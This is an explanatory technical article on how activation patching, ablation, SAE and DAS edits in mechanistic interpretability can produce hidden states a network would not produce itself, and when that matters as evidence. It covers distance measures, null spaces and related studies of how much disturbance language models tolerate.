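# Off-manifold activation interventions: when edits to a neural network's hidden states create states the network would not produce itself

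## Activation edits and the assumption behind them

Mechanistic interpretability studies which internal quantities a trained neural network forms and which parts of the network turn them into an output. Its main experimental tool is the causal intervention. A researcher pauses the network partway through processing an input, changes some of the values it has computed, lets the rest of the computation run, and compares the new output with the original. If the change turns a plural verb into a singular one, the researcher will usually conclude that those values encode grammatical number.

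Editing a network's activations can create a hidden state that no ordinary input would produce. Researchers call such a state off-manifold, or divergent. The later layers still process it, and sometimes the output is exactly what the researcher predicted. The value of that result as evidence depends on whether the prediction came true for the reason the researcher had in mind.

### From text to token scores

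Most of these experiments use transformers, which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes as the standard architecture behind GPT, Gemini and Claude. A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, which is a list of numbers: 896 of them in the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds two things to the vector at each position. In the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), lightly simplified, the update is

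h(new) = h(old) + a + f

where a is the output of the attention block and f the output of the feed-forward block, also called the MLP (multilayer perceptron). The running total at a position is the residual stream.

Attention computes a weighted mix of information from the current position and the positions before it. The MLP works on each position separately, so only attention moves information between positions. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes the residual stream as the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions. Editing it is therefore a strong intervention, because if a researcher overwrites the vector at some point, every later component that takes input from there uses the replacement.

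Each unit in an MLP computes a weighted sum of its inputs, w·x, and applies a nonlinear function. In the simplest case, the ReLU, the unit outputs max(0, w·x − b), which is zero until the sum exceeds the threshold b and then grows linearly. Many language models use a smoother function of roughly this shape. A ReLU unit whose sum never exceeds b on ordinary text contributes nothing to the network's output on that text, but an edit that pushes the sum past b activates it.

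After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

An *activation*, or hidden state, is the vector the network computes at one layer and one position while it processes an input. The *site* is the layer and position a researcher edits, or a set of such pairs.

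### One sentence, two runs

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, test edits on subject–verb agreement with prompts such as "The keys near the cabinet", which should continue with "are". If "keys" is changed to "key", the right verb is "is". The noun closest to the verb is "cabinet" in both cases, so copying the number of the nearest noun gives the wrong verb for the plural prompt. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, found two distinct mechanisms for agreement, depending on the syntactic structure of the sentence, so even a task this small can have more than one natural route to the answer.

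Activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, takes three passes through the network:

1. Run the network on "The key near the cabinet" and save the activation at the chosen site, say layer 6 at the second token. This is the *source run*.
2. Run it on "The keys near the cabinet" and record the output. This is the *target run*, which some papers call the base or destination run.
3. Repeat the target run, but overwrite the activation at the site with the saved one, and let the later layers continue from there.

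The usual measure is the *logit difference*, here the score for "is" minus the score for "are". Suppose it is −4 in the target run and +3 in the source run. Replacing the whole input then moves it by 7. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, call this change the *total effect*, T, and use it as their unit. If the patched run gives +1, the patch has an effect of 5, or about 0.71 T. Liu and Chen would also count the patch as a success, because the sign of the logit difference now matches the source prompt.

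The size of the effect depends on where the patch is applied. Before the first layer, the two prompts differ only at the second token, so replacing that vector is the same as replacing the whole input and gives exactly T. Several layers later, attention has copied some information about "keys" to later positions, and a patch at the second token does not change those copies. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that patching all positions of a layer always gives T when the prompts have the same length, but patching a single position may not.

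Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference more than other measures because it is unaffected by anything that raises both verbs' scores equally and is close to linear in the residual stream. They also warn that a patch that merely damages the network pushes its scores towards uniform, which lowers the score of the answer it was giving before. This weakness matters a good deal for unnatural edits. In the example, a patch that made the scores uniform would bring the logit difference from −4 to 0 and register as 0.57 T, although it supplied no information about grammatical number. They therefore recommend also looking at the two scores individually.

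### The general form of an edit

All the methods at issue have one form. Take the activation h at some site, replace it with an edited vector ĥ, and run the later layers on ĥ. What varies is how the researcher obtains ĥ:

- Whole-state patching sets ĥ to the entire activation from the source run.
- Ablation overwrites h, or part of it, with something meant to be uninformative, such as zeros or the dataset average.
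- Mean-difference addition adds to h the average activation for singular prompts minus the average for plural ones, sometimes scaled up.
- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) edit rebuilds h as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, often with the strength of one direction changed.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a rotation of activation space so that swapping a chosen subspace between runs produces the output a hypothesised algorithm predicts.

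Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) bring all of these into one formal theory in *Causal Abstraction*. Its basic operation, the hard intervention, replaces the function that computes a variable with a constant. The constant may be any value in the variable's range, even if no input would produce it. For an activation in Qwen2.5-0.5B, that would ordinarily mean any list of 896 real numbers.

Interchange interventions use values from a real run on another input, as a post by the Stanford AI Lab observes. This makes them look safer, but it only ensures that the network can produce the copied values, not the whole edited state. After the patch in the example, a vector computed from "key" appears alongside vectors at later positions that still reflect "keys", and the network may never produce that combination by itself.

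### Natural activations and the assumption under test

The *natural distribution* of a site is the distribution of its activations when the network runs unedited on inputs from a stated dataset. The *support* of that distribution is, roughly, the set of activations that can occur. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls an edited activation divergent if it lies outside the support for its intended class. An activation edited to mean "singular" is therefore divergent if it falls outside the support for singular sentences, even if it falls within the support for plural ones.

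*Manifold* is a looser word for the same region. In mathematics, a manifold is a smooth, possibly curved surface, typically with fewer dimensions than the space around it. Interpretability researchers mostly use the word for whatever region natural activations occupy, which they suppose is thin compared with the full space.

Which activations count as natural depends on the dataset. Liu and Chen's agreement prompts draw on 47 noun pairs and 8 prepositions, and an activation unlike any those prompts produce could be common when the same network processes recipes or computer code. Researchers also never observe the support directly. They have only a finite sample of activations, and nearly every edited vector matches none of them exactly. To call an edited vector off-manifold, they must first choose a rule for how close is close enough, and different distance measures imply different rules.

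Researchers who treat the result of an edit as evidence about the network's own mechanism assume that the edited state is, in Liu and Chen's words, "one the model could plausibly be in". Grant and colleagues call this assumption fundamental to causal interventions and say it often goes untested.

### Three claims an edit might support

Suppose the patch works and the network now outputs "is". We could draw at least three conclusions from this, and an unnatural activation could undermine them in different ways.

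The most ambitious claim is that *the network itself uses this representation*, meaning that on ordinary sentences it chooses the verb using this part of the activation and the same later computation. The Stanford AI Lab post illustrates the reasoning with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first adds the first two and stores their sum in a particular hidden state. On the input 1, 3, 5 it outputs 9, and on 4, 5, 6 it outputs 15. If the hypothesis is right, copying that hidden state from the second run into the first should give 4 + 5 + 5 = 14. The *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of such patched runs whose output matches that of the hypothesised algorithm. A match is evidence about the network's own method only if the later layers process the patched state as they process natural ones. Liu and Chen therefore call an edit "pernicious"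 for this kind of claim when its result depends on later computation that does not occur in natural runs with the same output.

A more modest conclusion is that *this direction suffices to control the output*. If an engineer wants singular verbs and adding a vector produces them, the edit has worked, however the model computed them. An off-manifold activation doesn't undermine this conclusion by itself, but it is a reason for caution about prompts the engineer has not tried. In any case, Heimersheim and Nanda hold that patching results apply only to the prompts used to obtain them.

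Showing that a component is necessary requires a different experiment. If copying the plural activation into the singular run produces "are", the activation is sufficient in that context. To test whether it is necessary in the plural run, researchers overwrite it there and check whether the model stops producing "are". Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. For example, if two sites both carry the plural and either is enough, copying one into the singular run produces "are", but overwriting only one in the plural run changes nothing.

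Unnatural activations can make a test of necessity overstate or understate a component's importance. Zeroing an activation may make the model get the verb wrong only because later layers receive input unlike any they normally get, so the component looks essential when it is not. The opposite error comes from backup heads, attention heads that do little for the task until a researcher disables the head that normally does it. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that these backups compensate for about 70% of the lost contribution, so the measured damage understates the original head's role.

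The harm therefore depends on both the edit and the claim it is used to support. In their talk slides, Grant and colleagues distinguish finding "a computational pathway that does X" from finding "the computational pathway that does X". An off-manifold edit can be good evidence for the first claim without supporting the second at all. Running more interventions helps only up to a point. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends looking for a pattern of results in which patching restores a behaviour, ablation destroys it and the effect carries over to new examples. It also lists off-distribution hidden states among the main risks. If every test produces the same kind of unnatural state, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

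### Where the worry came from

This concern was first raised about edits to inputs. Feature attribution methods rate how important each part of an input is, and researchers often make or check those ratings by deleting parts and watching how the output changes. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) objected that blurring part of an image or adding noise to it gives an input far from the data, so they replaced that part with plausible content from a generative model. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker and colleagues (2018) retrained the classifier from scratch on the altered images, since accuracy might otherwise fall because the images were unusual rather than because information was missing.

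Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, thought this argument too weak for a single trained model, because the deletion unambiguously caused the change in that model's output. They objected instead that training never shaped the model's response to inputs with parts deleted, so the response depends heavily on things like the random initial weights, which nobody expects an explanation to reflect. This objection applies almost unchanged to hidden activations.

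Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, extended this concern to activation patching. They compared two ways of corrupting a prompt: adding random noise to the vectors of key tokens, and swapping those tokens for similar ones. In a factual recall task on GPT-2 XL, peak effects were two to five times as high with noise as with swapping. In a name-completion task on GPT-2 small, noise made one attention head appear harmful, though earlier work had found it helpful. They suspected that noise pushes the network off distribution and breaks its normal mechanisms, but called their evidence tentative.

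Grant and colleagues turned to the edited activations themselves in a November 2025 paper, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They report that mean-difference patching, SAE reconstruction and DAS all produce activations that diverge from the natural distribution, and they distinguish harmless from pernicious divergence. They do not offer a principled way to tell whether the divergence from a given edit is harmless or pernicious for a given claim.

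## How replacing part of an activation leaves the natural distribution

Values copied from a real run are natural on their own, but the edited state as a whole may not be. Whether it is depends mostly on whether the network normally produces the inserted values together with the values left in place.

### Swapping coordinates between two activations

Suppose the natural activations for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. A source activation at (1, 0) and a target activation at (0, 1) both lie on the edge of the disc. Patching the first coordinate replaces the target's first number with the source's and keeps the target's second. The result is (1, 1), which is √2 ≈ 1.41 from the origin, outside the disc.

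Grant and colleagues use this construction to prove that coordinate patching can leave the natural region even when both activations lie inside it. If u is the source's offset from the centre and v is the target's, the patched point falls outside whenever u₁² + v₂² is greater than the squared radius. The proof shows that such pairs exist, but not how common they are. For two points picked uniformly at random from the disc, the probability is about 9.5%. Whether the patched point is natural also depends on which coordinate is copied. Copying the second coordinate instead of the first gives (0, 0), the centre of the disc. But if natural activations occupied only a thin ring of radius 1, the centre would be unnatural as well.

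A more general theorem covers any number of dimensions. Grant and colleagues call a set patch-closed if swapping coordinates between any two of its members always gives points in the set. They prove that a set is patch-closed exactly when it is the product of its projections, meaning it contains every combination of the values its coordinates can take individually.

The proof builds such a combination one patch at a time. Let t₁, t₂, …, t_d be any values where each tᵢ is the i-th coordinate of some member of the set. We start from a member whose first coordinate is t₁, patch in t₂ from a member that has it, then t₃, and so on until we reach (t₁, …, t_d). If no patch can leave the set, the set must contain every such combination. Among convex sets (those that contain the straight line between any two of their points), only boxes with sides parallel to the axes have this property. Some non-convex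 sets have it too, such as the four corners of a square aligned with the axes.

In a box, the value of one coordinate doesn't restrict the others, but correlated features break this condition. In the agreement example, suppose one unit is active after plural subjects and another is active when a plural verb should follow. On ordinary sentences, both are high or both are low. Patching only the first unit, with its value from a sentence of the opposite number, leaves one unit high and the other low, a combination that no sentence in the dataset produces.

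The theorem covers only which combinations can occur, regardless of how often they do. If two normally distributed coordinates have a correlation of 0.9, every combination of values can still have some tiny probability, in which case their support is the whole plane and no patch can leave it. But a patch that pairs a very high value with a very low one creates a state so improbable that the network would almost never produce it. Describing such cases requires a measure of distance.

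### Swapping one position among many

Whole-state patching copies an entire vector, so it cannot break correlations within that vector, but it can break correlations between vectors at different positions. The theorem also applies to a whole layer, with positions in place of coordinates. Patching one position is always safe only if any vector that can occur there can occur alongside any vectors elsewhere. This condition fails because attention makes the vectors at different positions depend on one another. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that the copied value may be incompatible with the run that receives it.

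Tanyel and Ayvaz separate the sites where patching can take the network off its natural distribution from those where it cannot. They call a site a *cut* if the output depends on the input only through the activations there. Everything else that the later layers use, such as the weights and the attention mask, must be the same in the source run and the patched run. They count two kinds of cut as *complete*. One is every position of a layer, for prompts of equal length with aligned tokens, in a network where each block reads only the previous block's output. The other is the readout, which is the last block's output at the final position. A *partial cut* is part of a layer, such as the single position patched in most published maps, where the input can still affect the output through other activations.

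After a patch at a complete cut, the later computation that determines the output is the same as in the source run. It therefore contains no unnatural states, but the patch also reveals little that changing the prompt would not. Patches at partial cuts are more useful for locating information, but they can mix activations from the source and target runs. In one of Tanyel and Ayvaz's examples, two movie reviews differ in an adjective and a verb. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching layer 2 at just one of these words has roughly half the effect of patching the entire layer, because the later layers still receive the other word's activations from the target run.

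Mixing activations from two runs can also overshoot the effect of the full source run. On a similar sentiment task in Pythia-410m, Tanyel and Ayvaz patched the whole state at the adjective and verb positions. The patch produced 120.3% of the total effect at layer 14 and 121.7% at layer 15, with confidence intervals that excluded values below 104%. The source run contains everything the patch copied but moves the logit difference by only 100%, so the excess must come from combining the two runs. Perhaps another position in the source run partly opposes the answer, and the mixed run lacks that opposition.

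Only one of the seven models Tanyel and Ayvaz tested on this task went above 100%, so whole-state patching does not usually overshoot. Learned directions exceed the whole-state effect far more often. Tanyel and Ayvaz conclude that an edit at a partial cut should be compared with the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, even if that effect is larger than the total effect.

### How the parts of a mixed run interact

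*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a component's apparent effect depends on the rest of the run. Its main test case is indirect object identification (IOI), in which GPT-2 small reads a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" and should continue with "John". The corrupted version of each prompt contains three unrelated names, so no name repeats.

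This dependence is large for one attention head in layer 9, a "name mover" that copies the answer to the output. Copying its clean output into the corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, but copying its corrupted output into the clean run lowers it by only 0.294. The two numbers would be equal if the head's contribution didn't depend on the other activations in the run. Their difference, 0.294 − 2.575 = −2.281, is the *interaction effect*.

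For smooth networks, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a bound on its size:

|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · κ

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses the component, and κ is the maximum curvature of the later computation over the region spanned by the natural and mixed runs. They also moved the patched outputs of six IOI heads gradually from their clean to their corrupted values, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

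Patching gives cleaner results when the prompts are similar. On agreement prompts that differ in one word, the two directions of patching rank the attention heads in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.996. On indirect object identification (IOI) prompts with unrelated names, the correlation in GPT-2 medium is 0.15.

A large interaction shows that the result depends partly on mixing original and replaced activations. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues gave the 26 heads of the known IOI circuit their corrupted outputs, the logit difference fell by 4.75, but when they did this to all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help with the task while the circuit is intact, but push towards the wrong name once it is corrupted. A large interaction does not prove that the mixed state is unnatural, because two components that the network needs together will interact even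 if every combination of their values is common. Conversely, if the later layers are linear over the relevant region, the interaction is zero however far apart the activations are.

Benchmarks may hide this problem. Researchers often test patching methods on transformers compiled from hand-written programs, where the correct circuit is known. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interaction larger than 0.00001 in 99 of 129 such programs, because the compiler stores each variable in its own subspace and most operations combine the variables additively. A method can do well on these programs without being tested on the interactions found in trained language models.

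### Where the replacement value comes from

To test whether a component matters, researchers replace its activation with another value. The usual replacements differ in whether the component would produce that value naturally and whether the value fits the other activations in the same run.

*Zero ablation* replaces the activation with zeros. Zero is the most common value for a ReLU unit that is usually off, but it may be unlike anything produced by a component whose output always contains a large constant part. Heimersheim and Nanda consider *mean ablation*, which inserts the dataset average, slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for most activations. But the mean can also differ from all the activations it averages. For example, if singular sentences put a unit near −1 and plural ones put it near +1, the mean lies in the empty space between them.

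With Gaussian noise, the researcher corrupts the embeddings of the key tokens, typically using noise with three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings, then restores one clean activation at a time to find those that bring the answer back. This places a natural activation among unnatural ones produced by the noise.

Zhang and Nanda found very different peaks when they compared noise with token replacement, and they looked for the cause in the attention of the IOI name movers. On clean prompts, these heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. Swapping one name for the other kept this pattern but reversed the names' roles. With noise, the heads split their attention between the two names, with 0.26 on one and 0.21 on the other.

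This split alone is weak evidence of a broken mechanism, because a network without information about which name was repeated might reasonably attend to both. Zhang and Nanda found stronger evidence by restoring the clean outputs of the S-Inhibition heads, which largely determine where the name movers attend. This should have supplied the missing information, but it recovered only 0.49 of the clean logit difference after noise, compared with 1.04 after token replacement. They suspect that noise also reaches the name movers by other routes, and they recommend token replacement wherever suitable tokens exist. Results from noise are also sensitive to the noise level. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the model can still give the right answer at a slightly lower level than the original experiments used.

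*Resampling* replaces a component's activation with its value on another input from the dataset. Over many draws, this preserves the component's distribution exactly but removes its relation to the rest of the run. In the terms of the patch-closure theorem, resampling can produce any state in the product of the projections.

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research published in 2022, uses resampling to test a complete hypothesis about a network. The hypothesis implies that certain inputs are equivalent for a given component. The researcher replaces the component's activation with its activation on a random equivalent input, does the same throughout the network, and checks whether performance stays about the same. Liu and Chen describe the method as a way to keep tests on-distribution, whereas Grant and colleagues list it among methods that introduce divergent activations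 on purpose. Both descriptions are fair, because each inserted value comes from a real input but the full set of values may not match what any single input would produce.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that replacing an activation can damage a prediction in two ways. *Deletion* removes information that the network needed, and only this damage measures the replaced component's importance. *Spoofing* inserts false information, which either makes the network treat the input as a different one or conflicts with the other activations so badly that later layers receive states that never occurred in training.

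To reduce spoofing, they replace the activation with a single constant a*, chosen to keep the network's predictions on the task as close as possible to the original ones:

a* = argmin over a of E[ L(M(X, a), M(X)) ]

M(X) is the normal output on input X, M(X, a) is the output with the component fixed at a, and L is the loss between them. No method whose replacement value is independent of the current input can have a lower average loss than the best constant a. Zero and mean ablation each use one particular constant, and the average loss under resampling is an average over many constants, so it can't be lower than the loss for the best one.

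On the IOI task, for the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation, and 17.7% as much as resampling. So resampling typically did more harm than mean ablation, even though resampling always inserts a natural value and the mean may be a value that no input produces. This makes sense if spoofing is the main problem, because an activation from another sentence carries specific and probably false information about this one, while an average is vague.

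Optimal ablation does not keep the network on its natural distribution either. It searches over all vectors, and its objective does not favour natural ones. Li and Janson start from the task mean and use gradient descent to minimise the loss. They acknowledge that some spoofing remains if every possible value of a component carries at least weak information.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching in activations from a second prompt over all forms of ablation, mainly because it is more precise. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds the components that distinguish the two people, but not those that only establish that the answer is a country. They mention as a secondary advantage that such patches tend to take the model less far out of distribution.

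For exploratory work they suggest prompts that differ in few respects, a choice the interaction bound also supports. But a prompt pair that differs very little may not reveal components that matter only in combination. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues only swapped the names in the IOI prompts, the interactions shrank, but the resulting ranking would have left all four of the circuit's induction heads out of the top 26. With unrelated names, one of those heads ranks second.

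### Measuring the distance

Researchers use several distances to measure how unnatural an edited activation is, and these can give conflicting results even in two dimensions. Suppose natural activations are spread evenly around a thin ring of radius 1, and patching produces the points (1, 1) and (0, 0), as in the earlier example.

| Measure | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0.41 | 1 |
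| Mahalanobis | 2 | 0 |
| Local-PCA residual, smallest over the ring | 0 | 1 |

The *nearest-neighbour distance* is the distance from the edited activation to the closest natural activation in the sample. Measuring it requires no assumption about the shape of the natural region, but the result depends on how densely the sample covers that region.

The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far a point lies from the mean μ relative to the natural spread in that direction. With covariance matrix Σ, it is

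√((ĥ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (ĥ − μ))

Mahalanobis distance is good at detecting broken correlations. If two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the point (1, 1) is at distance 1.03 from the mean and (1, −1) is at 4.47, although their Euclidean distances from the mean are equal. But it measures distance as if the data formed a single elliptical cloud. If natural activations are spread evenly around a circle, the empty centre scores 0, while every point on the circle scores 1.41. In a real network, the covariance matrix has hundreds or thousands of rows and is hard to estimate. Liu and Chen therefore compute the distance along the 200 directions in which natural activations vary most, and add a term for the part of the activation outside those directions.

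The *local-PCA residual* allows for curvature. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. Applied to a natural activation and its neighbours, it gives a flat approximation to the manifold near that activation, and the residual is the edited activation's distance from this approximation. Grant and colleagues keep enough directions to cover 95% of the local variance and take the smallest residual over all natural points. In the ring example, the residual for (1, 1) is zero, because the tangent line at (1, 0) passes through (1, 1). Liu and Chen instead use the 30 natural activations nearest to the edited one, which would give about 0.41 here.

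All three distances score one edited activation at a time. The *earth mover's distance* (EMD) compares the whole set of edited activations with a set of natural ones. For sets of equal size, each edited activation is paired with a different natural one so that the total distance is as small as possible, and the EMD is the average distance per pair. It can therefore detect when edited activations are concentrated in a small part of the natural region, even if each is close to a natural activation, but it does not show which edits left the natural distribution.

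Liu and Chen tested several measures of distance from the natural distribution at the edited site and found that none reliably indicated whether an edit was misleading.

### Three common methods, measured

Grant and colleagues used the EMD to check whether popular methods produce divergent activations. The mean-difference experiment, which comes from work on how a language model tracks which attribute belongs to which entity, adds a vector that should swap the pairing. The SAE experiment only reconstructs activations, without changing the strength of any latent. Another experiment uses Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that also learns how large a subspace to swap.

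| Method | Model and layer | Edited activations | Natural counterparts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference addition | Llama-3-8B-Instruct; layer 10 for the plot, all layers for the average EMD | 100 contexts, 4 token positions | Activations from prompts with the pairing already swapped |
| SAE reconstruction | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, layer 25 | 2,000 | The activations that the SAE rebuilds |
| Boundless DAS | A 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model, at the layer used in the original DAS experiment | 1,000 | Activations with the variable values that the swap should produce |

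Two finite samples from the same distribution never match perfectly, so the EMD between them is above zero even without an edit. Grant and colleagues therefore measured the EMD between the natural sample and the natural counterparts of the edited activations as a baseline. For all three methods, the EMD between the natural sample and the edited activations was larger than this baseline.

The paper shows the distances as bars without printing the values, so it is hard to judge how large the divergence is. The bars are also a poor basis for ranking the methods because the layers, sample sizes and tasks differ. For mean-difference addition, the paper plots layer 10 because it had the smallest EMD, so the plot shows that method at its best by this measure. For the SAE, it uses layer 25 because that seemed to be the only layer with a pretrained SAE in the paper's software library.

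The accompanying scatter plots show the natural and edited activations along the two directions in which the combined set varies most. An edit that shifts all activations the same way adds to that variation, so the plots can make the separation more visible than it would be along most other directions. But two clouds that overlap in a plot may be far apart in the thousands of dimensions it leaves out. Grant and colleagues caution that the comparison shows only that divergence is present. Divergence alone does not make the three methods invalid or the claims based on them wrong.

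## When an unnatural activation does no harm

An edited activation can lie far outside the natural distribution without changing the network's output at all. The simplest example involves only one weight matrix.

Let W = [1 1], so that W adds the two numbers in an activation. For h = (3, 2), the sum is 5. Adding v = (1, −1) changes the activation to (4, 1), but the sum is still 5 because Wv = 0. The vectors that W maps to zero form its *null space*. Adding 100v instead gives (103, −98), which may be unlike anything the network produces, but the sum is still 5. A distance measured at the edited site would be very large, even though the edit doesn't change the output of W.

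The individual products do change. The first coordinate contributes 3 of the 5 before the edit and 4 of the 5 after it, so measuring the first weight's share in the edited run would give 80% instead of 60%. Grant and colleagues therefore call such a divergence harmless to the matrix multiplication as a whole, but potentially harmful to claims about single weights.

The example also assumes that the activation affects the output only through W. Language models usually normalise a vector before multiplying it by the unembedding matrix. In a simplified version that divides h by its length, adding v changes the output from 5/√13 ≈ 1.39 to 5/√17 ≈ 1.21. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) identifies MLP units in GPT-2 small and LLaMA2 7B that work much like this. They write mostly to directions the unembedding nearly cancels, yet change the output through LayerNorm normalisation.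 In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), ablating three such units in GPT-2 Medium lowered the entropy of the next-token probabilities (how spread out they are) by over 3%. The same ablation changed nothing in a version of the model without LayerNorm.

### The behavioural null space

To allow for everything that happens after the edit, Grant and colleagues replace W with an arbitrary function ψ, usually all the later layers, and define the *behavioural null space* on a set of activations X:

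N(ψ, X) = { v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X }

Unlike the null space of a matrix, this set need not contain the multiples of its members. For example, let X contain 0 and 0.4, and consider one ReLU unit, ψ(x) = max(0, x − 1). Adding 0.5 gives 0.5 and 0.9, and the unit still outputs 0 for both. Adding twice as much turns 0.4 into 1.4, and the unit outputs 0.4. The set also depends on X. If X also contained 0.8, adding 0.5 would no longer be null, because the unit would output 0.3 for 1.3.

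A change in the behavioural null space can still mislead a researcher about a layer between the edit and the output. Suppose the next layer has two units and the final output is the larger of their values. On a natural input the units are at (1, 0), and an edit changes them to (0, 1). The output is 1 either way. A researcher who used the edited run to find out which unit determines the output on the natural input would pick the wrong one.

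In a large model, it is hard to show that an edit has exactly no effect on the output. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) studies vectors that researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour. It argues that such a vector is never unique, because adding anything in the null space of the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation, leaves the logits unchanged to first order. The remaining error grows as the square of the edit's strength. The Jacobian also differs between prompts, so a vector in the null space for one prompt may not be in it for another.

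Venkatesh and Kurapath added random unit vectors, orthogonal to the steering vector, at a middle layer of two models with 8 and 3 billion parameters. Classifiers then scored the generated text for traits such as politeness. On average the scores shifted by 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, below the 0.2 threshold they use for a negligible effect. When they tested 50 directions one at a time, though, the average shift was above 0.2 for three of the ten combinations of model and trait. A vector orthogonal to the steering vector is not necessarily in the null space, and a unit vector may be very short compared with the activation. So the experiments show that the models tolerate these disturbances fairly well, which is weaker than showing that the added vectors lie in the null space.

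### An unnatural combination that still gives the right answer

An edit can be harmless even along a direction that affects the output. Grant and colleagues describe a *behaviourally binary subspace*, which affects the output only through the signs of its coordinates. If an edit changes a coordinate's size but not its sign, the output stays the same.

In an example with invented numbers, a network processes phrases such as "nine keys" and stores two variables, *a* and *b*. Later layers use *a* to report how many keys there are. They use only the sign of *b* to choose the verb, "are" if it is positive and "is" if it is negative. On natural plural phrases, *b* happens to grow with the count, so that *b* = 0.2*a*.

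| Run | *a* | *b* | Count | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, "nine keys" | 9 | 1.8 | nine | are |
| Source, "two keys" | 2 | 0.4 | two | are |
| Target with the source's *b* | 9 | 0.4 | nine | are |

No phrase produces (9, 0.4), because nine keys always come with *b* = 1.8. The output still matches that of an algorithm with separate variables for count and grammatical number.

By itself this is a weak test, since an edit that did nothing would also pass it. Copying *b* from "one key", where it is −0.2, is a stronger test. The edited state (9, −0.2) is also unnatural, but the verb changes to "is" while the count stays at nine. This is good evidence that *b* controls the verb, provided the later layers use only the sign of *b*, which the researcher would have to establish separately in a real network.

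### Harmless for which claim?

The swap that produced (9, 0.4) does not undermine the claim that *b* sets the verb, but it does not justify concluding that the network represents count and grammatical number independently. On natural plural phrases *b* follows exactly from *a*, so the edit only shows that the later layers can process a combination that never arises naturally.

A claim about the next layer could also be wrong. A unit there might compute max(0, *a* − 5*b*) and have no effect on the output. It would be zero for every natural plural phrase, but 9 − 2 = 7 after the swap. A researcher studying that layer in edited runs would find a unit that seems to respond to the number of keys.

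Grant and colleagues argue that for this reason no list of harmless divergences can hold for every claim. If we reword a claim so that it permits a divergence it used to exclude, the list for that claim changes. In the example, the swap harms an account of the whole next layer but becomes harmless once the researcher narrows the account to the choice of verb. A universal list would have to treat some scientific claims as more important than others.

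Sometimes the researcher wants to edit the null space. DAS, for instance, sets aside part of the activation as irrelevant to the hypothesised algorithm, and the direct way to test this prediction is to replace the values there and see whether the output stays the same. But if an unnatural replacement changes the output, the result is ambiguous, because the subspace may matter only when its values are outside their natural range. Grant and colleagues outline a procedure for checking whether the off-manifold part of a given edit is null.

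### How much disturbance language models tolerate

Many edits that are not exactly null still barely change a trained model's output. In the interim report *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024), Heimersheim and Mendel took ten-token passages and rotated the last token's activation after the first layer of GPT-2 small in random directions, keeping its length fixed. The next-token probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, even though a rotation of that size moves the activation by 2 sin 20° ≈ 0.68 of its length. This flat stretch, or *activation plateau*, was missing when they started from random vectors instead of natural activations. Heimersheim cautioned that the contrast might show only that GPT-2 behaves strangely away from its natural distribution.

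In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved an activation in a straight line from one prompt's value to another's, again after the first layer. For dissimilar prompts, the output stayed close to that of the first prompt, jumped somewhere in the middle, and then stayed close to that of the second. For similar prompts in a small model, the output changed almost linearly. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in OLMo and Qwen2 models with up to 7 billion parameters, the jump was sharper in larger models and grew sharper with training. Randomly initialised models had almost no stretch where the output stayed nearly constant. Results were similar in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

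The computation inside a network may change even while its output stays flat. Janiak and colleagues compared the two ends of a typical path and found that hundreds or thousands of MLP gates had changed sign, although the output seemed to cross only one boundary. Because they compared only the end points, their count does not show how many gates switched during the flat stretches.

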